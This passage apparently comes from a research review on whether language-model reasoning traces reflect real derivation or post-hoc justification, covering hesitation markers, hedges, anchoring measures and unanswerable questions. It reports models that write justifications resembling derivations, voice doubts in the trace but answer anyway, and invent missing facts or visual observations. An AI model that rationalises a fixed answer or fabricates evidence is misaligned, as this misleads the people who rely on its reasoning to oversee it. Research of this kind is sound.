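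The published averages allow an estimate of how many inflection points occur in always-confident traces. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflection points per step, which implies that about 28% of all steps came from always-confident traces. At 0.020 per step, those traces would contain about 15% of the inflection points. The same calculation gives about 10% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both shares are minorities, but they are too large to justify "almost exclusively".

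The comparison group is also broader than the abstract suggests. It includes traces in which the probe's confidence starts at 89% and hardly moves, or dips once and recovers, and neither would be a large belief shift. Gemini's labelling instructions gave "Wait," and "Actually," as examples of backtracking, but told it to flag only genuine changes of course. If it followed them, it left out many uses of "wait" that didn't mark such a change, and the relationship between the word itself and confidence could be weaker than the table suggests.

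d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found a less consistent relationship with a different measure of uncertainty. They averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each response, and looked for reasoning shifts, where the model drops one strategy for another partway through. In responses with higher entropy, shifts were more likely on cryptic crosswords and on Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, but less likely on mathematics.

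This doesn't necessarily conflict with the probe results. A model can be sure of its answer and still have many ways to word the next sentence, which raises the entropy. The two teams also counted different events, since a reconsideration doesn't have to involve a new strategy. The probe's confidence in the answer is the more relevant measure for the claim that markers are more common in uncertain traces. It gave similar results for two large models, but both results come from one benchmark that mainly tests recall.

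### Does it coincide with a change of mind?

A model could write more markers such as "wait" on questions where it is unsure without placing them where its answer changes. Boppana and colleagues tested this by checking whether an inflection point followed within ten steps of a belief shift, which they defined as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next.

For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a belief shift as in stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, inflection points seemed to come before belief shifts on both datasets. Changing the window length or shift size altered the results substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple pattern.

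Scalena and colleagues compared the text before and after the commitment boundary, the sentence where the model's confidence jumps the most. They counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among the first three words. Across three models and three sets of questions, these words appeared at largely similar rates before and after the boundary, and no word shifted in the same direction for all three models. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent on both sides.

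This result need not contradict the twofold difference that Boppana and colleagues found, because they compared one trace with another, while Scalena and colleagues compared the beginning of a trace with its end. Scalena and colleagues also selected few traces, if any, in which the model was confident throughout. Both results would follow if models wrote more markers throughout their traces on hard questions, even after settling on an answer.

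A reader can therefore learn something from the number of markers in a trace, but not much from the position of a particular one. Comparing averages for the two halves of a trace could still miss a real connection, for example if markers clustered in the two or three sentences before the model dropped an interim answer. Scalena and colleagues had already identified these interim answers, so a natural next test would be to compare their positions with those of the markers.

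*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what models write after stating a first answer. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, these reflections mostly confirm that answer. Performative reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would honest checking if first answers were usually right.

#### Changing one's mind for the worse

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked whether shifts help. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces along the way. To find shifts, software first looked for cues such as "wait", and GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had really changed. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces.

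| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

For the smallest model, the paper's headline comparison pools all three tasks, with accuracy of 2.57% when there is a shift and 16.44% when there isn't. This is misleading, because more than four-fifths of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The results for mathematics are better evidence, but the gap there fell from 18 percentage points to about 8 in a statistical model that compared traces of the same problem. Much of the gap therefore arises because shifts are more common on problems the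 language model tends to get wrong.

The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because changing strategy makes most sense when the current one is failing. People who take medicine are likewise sicker on average than people who don't. Resampling from just before a shift could provide the right comparison, which is the same trace continued without it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define a formal "aha" moment, which requires that earlier checkpoints failed on the problem and rarely shifted, and that traces with a shift now do better than average. Fewer than 2% of samples qualified. For DeepSeek-R1, the model that prompted talk of aha moments, the published figures are hard to use. One passage reports shifts in at most 0.25% of its traces, and a table in the same work gives almost 5%.

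They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour and not a mechanism for self-correction. But a shift can be real without improving the answer. A model that abandons a correct method for a wrong one has reconsidered, and its answer was not fixed in advance. Low accuracy after a shift is therefore no evidence that the model did not really reconsider.

### Does writing it cause a change of mind?

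One way to test whether "wait" affects a model's answer is to stop the model from writing it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) blocked a list of such words and, according to Kou and colleagues, found that this reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained with reinforcement learning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) argues that the words trigger unnecessary reflection. Kou and colleagues also cite work by Qian and colleagues in which suppressing similar words did reduce accuracy, so the effect varies.

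Even if blocking "wait" doesn't change accuracy, it may change individual answers. The model may also still check its work without the word. In the theatre problem from earlier sections, it could write "375 + 57 = 432" with or without "wait" in front.

Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after a step that was already correct, then used a judge model to classify whether the continuation revised that step. For OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, the judge labeled 20.8% of continuations as revisions after "Wait," and 5.5% after the neutral "Next,". Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,", so any effect is not specific to that word.

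These figures probably overstate how often the model changed its mind. Changing a correct value should usually make it wrong, but fewer than 1% of the reported revisions did so. Most may have been rechecks that left the value unchanged. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators and a second measure, based on changed values, failed its validity check.

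A stronger prompt does change answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their models a second time with the added instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 answers, the second run corrected 50,574 wrong ones and made 23,500 right ones wrong. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, because the model made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

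Besides adding "wait", the instruction tells the model to reconsider and to work step by step. The alternative wordings all asked the model to reconsider too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of "wait". The experiment does show that a second look can help a model whose spontaneous shifts seldom led to right answers. The gain was larger for responses with high entropy.

#### When a check is only decoration

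A marker often introduces a check, and the check might affect the answer even if the marker does not. Zhao and colleagues measure the influence of each step in a trace on the answer with the True-Thinking Score. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered. The score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

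With invented probabilities, the check at the end of the theatre problem might give these results:

| Earlier steps | "Check: 375 + 57 = 432, so 375 is right" | Probability of answering 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.97 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.93 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.70 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 |

Altering the check lowers the probability by 0.04 when the earlier steps are intact and by 0.60 when they are not, so the score is ½ × (0.04 + 0.60) = 0.32. Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test would give this check no credit, but the second pair of rows shows that the model can use it to recover from an error. If the model ignored the check, the last two probabilities would be almost equal and the score would be close to zero.

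Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little influence "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some of these steps were self-checks, but most were intermediate calculations, so a low score is not specific to self-checks. Like the deletion test, the score doesn't measure what a step contributes to the sentences after it.

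A high score also doesn't show that a step reconsiders the answer, because a step can influence the answer just by repeating it. The sentence "So the answer is 375" checks nothing, but it would score well on the altered trace because the model could copy the number from it.

Zhao and colleagues' examples show that the wording of a self-check provides little evidence of whether the model uses it. In one trace with altered numbers, the model followed a correct self-check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored a correct one and gave a wrong answer. Steering the model's activations at a decorative check could also make it use the check and correct the earlier error, even though the text of the check stayed the same. The steering direction came from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps.

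## What do hedges and other wording reveal?

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "might" or "perhaps". One might expect more hedges in a trace that works towards an answer than in one that defends an answer the model already has, since there is little reason to sound unsure about a fixed conclusion. Most research on wording instead tests whether hedges and words like "because" predict a correct answer. That helps to catch errors, but a model can justify a right answer or reason its way to a wrong one. Only a few experiments have used text whose origin the researchers knew.

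### Wording and correct answers

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare the hedges in a trace with its signs of checking. If h is the number of hedges and v is the number of verification words, such as "check" or "verifying", the hedge-to-verify ratio is

h / (v + 1)

A trace with three hedges and two verification words scores 3 / 3 = 1. Without the verification words it would score 3, which suggests more unresolved doubt. A trace with no hedges always scores 0.

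The word lists came from four language models, each asked five times for 50 words that people use when unsure and 50 that people use when testing an answer. A word stayed on its list if at least three models each gave it at least three times. The ten most typical words of each kind became seeds, and the hedging seeds include "possibly" and "maybe".

Models express doubt in different ways, so the team adapted the lists to each of the seven models it tested. For each model, they took every word or short phrase that appeared in at least nine of 90 traces and compared it with the two sets of seeds, using a program that represents meanings as numbers. They added a phrase to a list if it was clearly closer to that list's seeds than to the other's. The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it involves some human judgement, because the team set each model's cutoffs by inspecting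 which phrases they let in.

Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, general knowledge and mixed reasoning. The table shows how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.70 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.74 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.75 |
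| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.75 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.78 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.79 |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't include a plain count of hedges, so it can't show what dividing by the verification words adds.

Traces with no hedges made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of them ended in a right answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge. One person rechecked the 54 wrong answers in the hedge-free group and judged that only eight were real mistakes, which would raise that group's accuracy to 99.4%. But nobody rechecked the wrong answers in the other group, so 96.1% is the fairer figure to compare with 75%.

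Some of the difference may come from length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain a hedge. For three of the models, the developers release only a condensed summary of the trace, and these summaries were twice as likely as full traces to contain no hedges. Style also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges for 53% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none for only 1%. That 1% was seven questions, and Gemini got three of them wrong. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt or model that avoids hedging could distort the score, and that they haven't tested this.

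A model that had the answer before writing any steps would probably also write them without hedges, so the absence of hedges could indicate both a correct answer and one chosen in advance. It could equally indicate neither. The first four steps of the theatre calculation contain no hedges, although the model needed every one of them to reach 375.

#### Causal words in explanations of labels

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, studied more kinds of wording. They had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro read transcripts of mathematics lessons, label what the teacher was doing (such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning) and briefly explain each label. Trained educators had already labelled the transcripts, so the team could tell which of the models' 30,300 labels were right.

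They then trained simple classifiers to predict this from the words of the explanation alone. The best one had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive calls that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Based on the published accuracy, precision and recall, about 54% of the test set was positive, so a detector that labeled every case positive would score 0.70.

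Causal words such as "because" and "therefore" appeared 0.18 times per 100 words in explanations of correct labels and 0.12 times in explanations of incorrect labels. The difference was statistically significant but too small to help a reader judge a single explanation. If explanations average 20 words, about one in 28 explanations of correct labels would contain a causal word, compared with one in 42 for incorrect labels. Tentative words such as "might" were more common with incorrect labels, as were "insight" words such as "think" and "realize". Contrast words such as "but" and "however" showed no significant difference.

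Counting words can also lead to misinterpreting them. In one explanation of a wrong label, Gemini wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues present this "might" as a sign that the model was uncertain about its label, but it expresses doubt about the measurement the class was discussing. The same sentence contains "because", which is supposed to go with correct labels.

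The classifiers also learned from words that have little to do with confidence. For the label "restating", "verbatim" was a sign that the label was right and "rephrase" a sign that it was wrong, because a teacher who rephrases a student is not restating. When an explanation contradicts its label like this, anyone who knows the definitions could spot the error.

The main limitation for telling derivation from justification is that Ahtisham and colleagues describe all of these texts as post-hoc justifications. If they are right, "because" distinguishes good justifications from bad ones, but the experiment contains no derivations to compare them with.

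Wording isn't necessary for predicting whether an answer is correct. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used the model's uncertainty about each token instead. Their predictions reached an AUC of 0.807 with five small models on school mathematics and logic problems, and uncertainty fell more steeply in the traces that ended correctly. A steep fall might mean that the model found its answer while writing, but they tested only whether the answer was right.

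### Do hedges match the model's confidence?

A hedge would be more informative about a model's state if the model reliably used it at a particular level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this for 13 models on 11 datasets. They required only that a model use a word like "perhaps" consistently, not that the word mean what it means to people.

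The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict it. Suppose a model uses "perhaps" in three sentences, and two, four and six out of ten new responses contradict them, respectively. Its confidence in the sentences is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the value of "perhaps" for that model and dataset is the average, 0.6.

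These values were fairly accurate on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other datasets the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but for some models this depended largely on Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they removed it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for one small Qwen model.

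So the presence of a hedge matters, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" often adds little information. This fits the SELFDOUBT results, in which the group with no hedges stood out. The two experiments used different kinds of text, though. Liu and Cohan studied final answers and prompted the models to hedge when uncertain, so the same values may not apply to traces.

Even if hedges perfectly matched this kind of confidence, they would not show when the model settled on its answer. Agreement between samples shows only that the model reliably reaches the same answer. A model could work through the theatre problem ten times and reach 375 every time, yet have no answer in any of those attempts until it had written the steps.

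### Traces written from a given answer

Comparing derivation with justification requires reasoning traces of known origin. Developers sometimes have good answers to train a model on but no reasoning to go with them, so they give a model the question and the answer and have it write the steps in between. This method, called reverse chain-of-thought generation, produces post-hoc traces because the model is given the answer first.

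Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose three measures of how strongly such a trace depends on the answer, which they call anchoring:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the trace. It ignores words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much less uncertain the model is about the next token of the trace when it can see the answer, averaged over the trace.
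- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the trace.

For the third, let Q be the question, T the trace and Y the answer. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given some context C, is

ℓ(Y | C) = (1 / |Y|) log₂ P(Y | C)

where |Y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The score is the fraction of the original uncertainty that the trace removes, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

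[ℓ(Y | Q, T) − ℓ(Y | Q)] / [−ℓ(Y | Q)]

Suppose the average log-probability is −2 bits per token before the trace and −0.5 after it. The score is (−0.5 + 2) / 2 = 0.75. In the train question, where the answer is a single letter, the probability of C would have risen from 25% to about 71%.

#### Sound reasoning also predicts its answer

The difficulty with the third measure is that good reasoning is supposed to make its answer predictable. Someone who reads that 11:40 plus 35 minutes is 12:15 can predict C, whether the writer worked this out or started from C. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning will have some predictive power and treat only a disproportionately high score as suspicious. With invented probabilities, the train question shows how hard it would be to say what is disproportionate:

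| How the model wrote the trace | Probability of C from the question alone | Probability of C after the trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked the answer out | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The researchers gave it C, then hid C for scoring | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| It knew the answer at sight | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

The real derivation scores the same as the trace written from a supplied answer, and the model that had its own answer in advance scores lowest. Trajectory anchoring has a similar problem. If a model already has C as its answer, showing it C adds no information, so its uncertainty about the next token should hardly change and the score should be close to zero. So neither measure would detect a pre-committed answer in an ordinary trace. Peng and colleagues designed them for answers supplied from outside, where they make more sense.

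Their results for supplied answers do show a large difference. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write traces for questions that people had asked chatbots, with reference answers from a stronger model. Trajectory anchoring averaged about 0.32 when the model could see the answer and 0.02 when it couldn't. Probabilistic anchoring averaged about 0.06 with the answer and 0.003 without it. Both probabilistic scores are low, probably because the answers were long replies and most of their wording remains hard to predict.

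But the comparison is not quite between justification and derivation, because Peng and colleagues scored the traces written without the answer against the same reference answer, rather than the answer those traces led to. If the question asks for a cat's name and the reference answer is "Pixel", a trace that sensibly arrives at "Biscuit" will do little to predict "Pixel". The low scores show that the model wrote without seeing the reference answer, but not how a derivation would score on its own conclusion.

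#### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tried to make these traces look more like derivations. In one prompt, they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and in another they warned it more strongly. They also developed a method in which the model first writes an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fills it in. The scores below are rescaled so that 0 is the average for traces written without the answer and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods.

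| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared words but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. On their account, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

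That explanation goes further than the evidence. Trajectory anchoring shows that the answer helps to predict the text, but evasive text could be harder to predict without the answer for other reasons. The effect also nearly disappeared with a second model, Qwen3-8B, where the score rose from 49.6 to 50.8 with the first instruction and 50.4 with the second. An earlier version of the work used an entropy-based measure instead, which seemed to show the same increase. The team replaced that measure because the increase was no longer reliable when they reran it with a better baseline.

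The results also show that such traces can easily pass as derivations. Peng and colleagues call a trace "authentic reasoning" if it scores below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring. The model had the answer in view for every trace, yet 38% met this standard with no special instruction and 55% did with the outline method. The outline may produce better training data, but the answer still came before the reasoning.

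They also had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read each trace alongside the answer and rate how much the answer seemed to drive the trace. Neither model's ratings differed much between traces written with no special instruction and traces written under the instruction to hide the answer. Every rated trace was written from a given answer, so the ratings can't show whether either model would recognise a trace written without one.

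### How people explain choices they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran a similar comparison with people in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, an effect called choice blindness.

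A follow-up study, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices. Eighty people each chose between the faces in 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenters had swapped. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those cases and some unusable recordings, the team had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some were about 20 words long, while for others the experimenter encouraged the participant to talk for up to a minute.

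Participants' explanations of choices they had never made were generally hard to tell from their explanations of real ones. One participant said of a face they had rejected that "the eyes were very big and beautiful". The team had expected huge differences, since someone explaining a choice they never made should presumably hesitate, or at least have less to say. In the longer explanations, six common hedges, including "perhaps" and "I think", made up 3.6% of the words for real choices and 3.9% for swapped ones. There was also no significant difference in pauses, laughter, or the use of "I" and "me", which earlier research had found to be less common in lies.

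Two differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, both only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. But the published summary lists 47 comparisons for these explanations, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results among that many on average. Neither difference survives a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appeared in the recordings from the 2005 experiment. *On knowing and motivating one's choices* (Lind, 2006), a student thesis on those recordings, also found only a few differences, which were hard to interpret.

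A small effect could still exist. Hedges, pauses and laughter were mostly slightly more common for swapped choices, and 163 explanations may be too few to detect such a difference. But the same kinds of measure showed more than twenty significant differences between men and women, so the method could detect larger differences.

The comparison also doesn't show how people sound when they are still deciding, which limits how far it applies to language models. People explained their real choices after making them, so both sets of explanations were post-hoc. The sets differed in whether the person had really made the choice. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility, which goes back to earlier work by Nisbett and Wilson, that people partly invent their explanations even for real choices. If so, the two sets may sound alike because people produce them in much the same way. The experiment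 does show that fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a stated reason is true.

### Has any wording separated derivation from justification?

No hedge, causal word or other stylistic feature in these experiments has been shown to distinguish a model that reasoned its way to an answer from one that justified an answer it already had. Trajectory anchoring comes closest, but measuring it requires the model's token probabilities and the suspected answer, so a reader can't detect it from the text alone. It probably works only when the suspected answer came from outside the model.

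The number of reconsiderations is the best-supported sign in the text itself, because Boppana and colleagues compared it with their probe's confidence in the answer rather than with whether the answer was correct. The two are linked only on average.

For a more direct test, researchers could save the trace a model writes to answer a question it can't answer without one. They would then give a fresh copy of the model the same question and that answer, and ask it to write the reasoning. Since the model, question and answer would be the same, the answer's correctness couldn't explain any difference in wording. Peng and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but its answers came from another model.

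## What happens when a question cannot be settled?

The theatre problem from earlier sections asks how many seats are usable. If the number of broken seats is left out, a model that works through the problem can get to 432 seats, the count before broken ones are subtracted, but no further. A model that is only filling in the expected shape of a solution has no reason to stop there, and may assume a number of broken seats, subtract it and report a total. The proposed sign of reasoning is that the model doesn't settle a question its input leaves open.

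If leaving an unanswerable question open is a sign of genuine reasoning, models should give definite answers to such questions more often in post-hoc traces than in genuine ones. The best evidence would be finding this difference in traces of known origin. It would also help if doubts in a trace usually appeared in the answer, which is what the experiments below mostly test. The sign would fail if models often gave definite answers after genuine reasoning, or left questions open without it.

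### Suspecting a flaw and answering anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, created unanswerable mathematics questions by writing formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), by pairing the story from one school problem with the question from another, and by deleting a necessary fact from school and competition problems. GPT-4o then judged whether each response abstained, meaning that it pointed out the missing information and either asked for it or declined to answer. The table covers 582 school problems with one number deleted.

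| Model | Average tokens, complete question | Average tokens, number deleted | Abstained when number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B (chat model) | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |

The reasoning models wrote far more when a number was missing, but all except o1 abstained less often than the chat models. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

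The models did tend to notice the problem. GPT-4o also checked each step for doubt about whether the question could be answered, and found some in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the school problems, on average by the second step. So in at least 79% of cases the model suspected a flaw and still didn't abstain. These figures cover only flawed questions, so they don't show how often GPT-4o would find doubt in traces on complete ones. But word counts also suggest that the models notice missing information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 14 times per 1,000 tokens when a number was missing and 3.5 times when it wasn't. These hedges, which the previous section treated as predictors of error, therefore also become more common when a question can't be settled.

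Some answers counted as failures may be honest about what is unknown. Suppose a model replied that 412 seats are usable if 20 are broken. The reply doesn't claim to know how many seats are broken, which the question leaves out, but it wouldn't count as abstaining because the model neither declined to answer nor asked for the number.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, gave five reasoning models 1,311 incomplete problems to test whether they would ask for the missing information. The models asked about 25% of the time when given only the problem, and about 50% when also told to ask if necessary. The team could read the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus. When these two models failed to ask for a missing fact, they recognised the need to ask in about 20% of the traces. In one, the model wrote that "the best approach here is to request more details"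 and drafted a question for the user, then solved the problem anyway.

The 20% is probably too low, because the judge read only the first ten steps of longer traces. DeepSeek-R1's failing traces contained, on average, at least 37 steps with a word such as "wait" or "but". The judge also looked for more than doubt. In about 75% of the failing traces, the model worked on the gap, for instance by assuming a value for the missing fact. This behavior is closer to the suspicion that Fan and colleagues counted.

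Deleting the question itself had a different effect. One such problem said only that a bicycle was travelling at 20 feet per minute, which left the model nothing to solve. The model made up a goal in more than 90% of the failures on these problems and recognised the need to ask in no more than 5%. Because the model had to invent the question first, this is the clearest case of a model trying to produce a certain form of answer.

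### Did the model know that it couldn't answer?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that models recognise when a problem is flawed but fail to act on it. They told five open models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of a set of flawed competition problems.

Models failed to abstain in two ways. In some cases, the model invented a missing detail and gave a definite answer. In others, it used up its 10,000 tokens without reaching a conclusion, often after noticing the flaw. Because both count as failures to abstain, a low abstention rate makes forced answers seem more common than they are.

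Liu and colleagues interrupted the failing traces and made the models answer. In more than half of the traces that never finished, the model could correctly abstain when interrupted. The team also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and they often could, but this shows only that a model can find the problem once someone has told it there is one.

Probes trained to tell answerable from unanswerable questions became more accurate as the trace went on, passing 0.8 for most models by the end. This is consistent with a model discovering the flaw in the question as it writes. But there was no text-only comparison, so the probes may partly have detected doubts the model had already written. The evidence is stronger for the claim that the information was available to the model than for the claim that it acted "knowingly".

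#### Doubts that stop at the trace

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, ran a similar test on vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. They made pairs of simulated videos of simple physical events, such as dice falling down steps. One video in each pair showed the outcome, while the other hid it behind a wall or stopped before it happened. Other cases used an intact video but a faulty question, such as one about the weight of a colour. With an ordinary prompt, the sixteen models abstained on 3% to 49% of the unanswerable cases.

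Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 100 failures from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% contained an invented observation. In one answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object entering the frame, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounding, but the video showed none of this. In 17% to 24% of failures from the three models with readable traces, doubt about the visual evidence appeared in the trace but not in the answer.

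This count is better checked than the others. Two team members labelled 100 failures without seeing the judge's labels, and their labels for doubt matched in 92% of cases. The judge had an F1 score of 0.91 against their labels.

The effect of these doubts is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 4 to 13 percentage points more often with reasoning than without it, while Qwen3-VL mostly abstained less often. On one set of faulty questions, Qwen's reasoning version abstained 72% of the time and its ordinary version 82%. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini abstains when it has doubts, while Qwen answers anyway. But they counted doubts only in failures, which leaves out traces where doubts led the model to abstain, so the figures can't show what share of its doubts either model acted on. With about 100 traces per model, the difference in doubt rates, 20% for Gemini and 24% for Qwen,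 could also easily be due to chance.

The probing and steering results are more informative, though they come from another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe trained on one kind of unanswerable case could detect another kind with an AUC of up to 0.91. It did nearly as well on cases where the model had answered anyway. The researchers also steered the model towards "unanswerable" on questions about videos that it could answer. This raised abstention from 11% to 54% when the prompt included an invitation to say "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% when it didn't. Two other model families showed this dependence on the prompt only partly or not at all.

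Prompts also had a large effect without steering. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised its abstention from 30% to 83%, with no loss of accuracy on the answerable videos. A definite answer must therefore partly reflect what the model infers the user wants. People taking an exam also assume that every question has an answer, and they may still work hard to find it.

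### Contradictions that nobody resolves

Even when a question has an answer, the evidence available to a model may support several. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) studied such cases with 27 datasets on abduction, which means inferring the explanation behind some evidence, as a detective or a doctor does. They tested eight language models and used another, gpt-oss-120b, to classify the steps in the eight models' reasoning traces.

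One of the codes, unresolved contradiction, applies to a step if a later part of the trace contradicts its claim and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. For example, if a model wrote that a theatre has 432 seats and later used 423 without comment, the code would apply to the earlier step. It wouldn't apply if the model added that it had miscopied the number.

Within each dataset, wrong traces contained more unresolved contradictions than right ones from the first steps. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest signal in a trace that the answer will be wrong. Length could explain at least part of the difference, because longer traces were less accurate and an early claim in a long trace has more text after it that might contradict it. The team reviewed samples of the judge's output but did not systematically measure its reliability.

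The worked example doesn't fit the coding rule well. In a mystery about a stolen book, the model that got it wrong accused a character called Rusty in its first sentence and interpreted the remaining clues to fit that accusation. That is premature commitment, which is different from making a claim and later contradicting it. The correct trace named the real culprit, Uncle Ezra, just as early.

Another of their cases is closer to what the sign is meant to detect. GPT-5.6-Luna had to identify a murderer in a department store. It wrote that Justin Tanner was "a likely suspect", wondered if he was a red herring, and said it needed to check the security footage. It then answered Ed Puckett, but the murderer was Tanner. The judge found three unresolved contradictions and no step that ruled anyone out. The trace has the short headings of a condensed summary, though, so the reason for choosing Puckett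 may be in text that the developer doesn't release.

Salimi and colleagues also looked at evidence that arrives gradually. Models received details of a cyberattack in four to six batches and had to name the attacker after each one. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, they gave the same name every time. Only about 20% of the final answers were right, so in at least 235 episodes a model repeated the same wrong name throughout. The models often failed to revise their first guess, but the rules required a name after every batch, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down to a minimum. The results therefore don't show whether the models would have justified their first guesses in a reasoning trace.

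### Staying unsettled without words

If the pressure to finish comes partly from writing, a model that reasons without text might behave differently. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers before it produces a word. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so it can turn the activations after any repetition into an answer. This lets researchers follow the probability of each option over 30 repetitions without training a probe.

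Researchers wrote 260 four-option questions and a second version of each in which another wrong option replaced the right one. The probabilities gradually concentrated on one answer when a correct option was available, but stayed spread out through all 30 repetitions when there was none.

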